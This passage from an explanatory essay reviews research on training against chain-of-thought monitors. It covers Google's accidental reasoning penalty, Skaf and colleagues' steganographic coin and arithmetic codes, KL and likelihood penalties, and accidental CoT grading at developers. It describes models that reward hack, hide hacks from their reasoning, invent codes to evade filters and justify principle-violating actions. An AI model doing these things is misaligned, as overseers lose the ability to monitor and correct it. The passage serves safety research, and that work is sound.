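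Some test tasks should look different from the training tasks. Baum warns that an agent able to recognize alignment training could learn to follow safety rules during that training and ignore them elsewhere.

### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example of this from one of Google's own training runs, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026).

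Over the course of training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so someone who looked only at the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working.

If those features track the number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Much of the 61% drop may therefore have come from the model using fewer telltale words when it did mention a hack. A monitor that read the reasoning carefully could still have found mentions of nearly two thirds of the hacks at the end.

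In a comparable run where the reward was computed without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the increase in hacking. RL rewards any hack that the task's scoring does not detect, so hacking could have increased without the penalty.

### Where the reasoning goes

Baker and colleagues had reported the same pattern in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they penalized a model for mentioning a particular reward hack in its reasoning, it stopped mentioning the hack but kept using it. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues point out in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) that this result doesn't show what happened to the reasoning. The model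 might have been writing it in a disguised form, doing it internally without writing it down, or not needing it at all. A monitor might be able to recover the reasoning from the text only in the first case.

To investigate, Skaf and colleagues trained models on tasks that are hard to do without written reasoning. The reward was

reward = task score − penalty for forbidden strings in the reasoning.

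The monitor was a text filter that looked for exact matches to forbidden strings. In an arithmetic task, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to avoid one forbidden string, then seven, then about 70. Each time, it switched to an equivalent that wasn't forbidden and kept solving the problems the same way.

In another task, the same kind of model had to track a coin through a series of flips without using the usual words for its two sides. In one of the three final training runs, the model learned a substitute code within six hours. To test whether this model relied on its coded notes, Skaf and colleagues began its reasoning with a fixed coded value, whatever the coin's real position. A fixed value is right about half the time, so a model that relies on its notes should answer correctly about as often. Accuracy over 320 problems fell from 98% to 55% or 56%, depending on the value. It stayed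 at 98% when the opening contained no coded value.

The third experiment tested whether a model that learned to replace penalized words would also replace words it had never been penalized for using. A 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about what characters in a story knew or believed, and lost reward for naming certain characters in its reasoning. It began using substitutes almost immediately, both for those names and for names that appeared only in the test stories. Its score on the task dipped when it first avoided the names, then recovered as the substitutes became more common. Skaf and colleagues worry that a mild penalty, such as one for profanity, could similarly teach a model to disguise more serious reasoning. Their experiment doesn't show this, because the new names belonged to the same obvious category as the penalized ones.

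Skaf and colleagues call reasoning steganographic when the monitor can't detect it and the model relies on what it wrote. The coin code met both conditions, but using such a code is easier than writing reasoning that appears to answer a different question, which Schulz and colleagues found hard to teach. With the coin code, the model openly worked on the assigned problem, and a human reader or a capable language model could probably have understood some of the substitutes.

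The researchers also made disguised reasoning more likely to emerge. In the arithmetic and coin tasks, they added the penalties only after the model had learned the task, and they penalized very short responses so that it could not just stop writing. The experiments therefore show that this kind of training can produce disguised reasoning, but not how often it would in a commercial training run.

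### From forbidden words to likelihood

None of these penalties was a base model's likelihood, so the results apply to likelihood only by analogy. The analogy is imperfect because every string has a log-loss, so a likelihood penalty would also apply to substitutes that a list of forbidden strings misses.

The penalty for using a substitute may be very small. Suppose a substitute adds 7 nats of surprisal the first time it appears and little after that, because the reference model then assigns it a higher probability based on the context. Skaf and colleagues' arithmetic and coin runs included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. At that weight, 7 nats would reduce the reward by 0.007, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The story runs used a stronger penalty that adjusted automatically during training, and the model still developed substitutes. All the runs included a KL penalty,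 so these experiments can't show how much it held the models back.

A likelihood penalty can also lower the anomaly score without changing the harmful behavior. Suppose a run of 1,000 tokens has a total log-loss of 2,000 nats, of which a harmful command contributes 12. Dropping the command lowers the loss by 12 nats, but making everything else 1% more predictable, for example with blander prose, lowers it by about 20. If the penalty is 0.01 units of reward per nat, the agent will keep the command whenever it adds more than 0.12 units of reward.

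*OPERA* (2026) trains models with a perplexity-based reward that measures how much a reasoning step raises the probability of the reference answer. A step that raises it from 0.2 to 0.4, for example, gains 0.69 nats. The reward does not depend on how ordinary the step itself looks, so a strange step would score well if it helped, and fluency alone would earn nothing. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when a model is rewarded for ordinary-looking reasoning.

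The closest evidence comes from KL penalties, which partly reward low log-loss. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, a model playing a teacher learned to stay silent, a bad strategy that fit within its KL budget. But the model wrote only the conversation, so there was no separate reasoning to examine.

*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes a way to predict which penalties are risky. The method is to separate the reward for a model's output from the reward for its reasoning and check whether the two conflict. In a coin-tracking task, a length penalty conflicted with the need to write down each step, and the model switched to abbreviations that no longer showed clearly what it was thinking. Penalties that do not conflict with the task should do less damage.

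By this standard, penalizing the log-loss of useless filler should be fairly safe, since the model loses nothing by dropping it. The danger is greater when the most rewarding plan requires reasoning to which the reference model assigns low probability. Sullivan and Koller's theorem that limiting drift limits reward suggests that reward and the penalty can conflict even on legitimate tasks, though the conflict may come entirely from the answers rather than the reasoning.

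### The case for training on the score

A KL penalty is still useful because it discourages the random characters and mixed languages that can make reasoning hard to read. A small KL(agent||reference) also constrains the agent regardless of how it was trained, whereas a word filter gives no comparable guarantee once a model has learned to get around it.

Training an agent against log-loss makes a small divergence from the pretrained model weaker evidence of good behavior. Before training, bad runs may tend to have higher log-loss than good ones. Training favors the bad strategies with the lowest log-loss, so those that remain are the hardest for the detector to find. A developer can reasonably use a log-loss penalty to keep text readable and rely on other evidence about what the agent is doing.

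### What it costs to keep a check out

*Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique* discusses a strict version of the opposite policy, never training on the method used to catch misbehavior. Google follows a similar policy for its monitors of reasoning. In *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Google as saying that it uses the monitors' findings to strengthen its safeguards but avoids using their outputs as a training signal.

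The main drawback of keeping a detector out of training is that the developer can see a problem but can't train directly against the evidence of it. The developer can instead repair the task or scoring rule that rewarded the behavior, but this takes longer. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its production RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt its review process, Xataka reports. Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Some misbehavior may also remain in the finished model because the developer could not train on the best available signal of it.

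Developers also have commercial reasons to tidy up reasoning that users can see, as Skaf and colleagues note. They could instead show users a rewritten version and keep the original for the monitor, but this requires a second model to do the rewriting, and users would no longer see what the agent wrote.

Keeping a check separate from training also takes engineering work, and the largest developers have failed at it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI describes its own accidental grading of reasoning in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. A developer who relies on a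 held-out check should therefore log exactly which text each reward function receives and test that it doesn't include the model's reasoning.

Even without such errors, a check can gradually lose its independence as people use it to make decisions. Suppose a developer trains 16 versions of an agent that all misbehave equally often, and their scores on the held-out check differ only by chance. The best score will be about 1.8 standard deviations better than average. If the developer releases that version because of its score, the score is no longer fair evidence that the version is safe. Retesting on new tasks removes the effect of luck, but a version that can evade the check will still score well. The final decision should therefore also draw on a check that played no part in choosing the version.

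Reasoning can become misleading even if no reward depends on it. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to grade models' reasoning on a scale from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated, meaning the model was justifying a conclusion it already favored). The grader saw the user's request, the reasoning and the written principles the model was supposed to follow. As RL continued, models on every task increasingly justified behavior that violated those principles. The grader could detect the overall trend, but the paper warns that such justifications can also persuade a monitor that a harmful action is acceptable. Mowshowitz suspects that indirect pressure is one reason reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. Keeping a monitor out of the reward removes the direct incentive to fool it, but the developer still has to keep comparing the monitor's verdicts with what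 the agent did.
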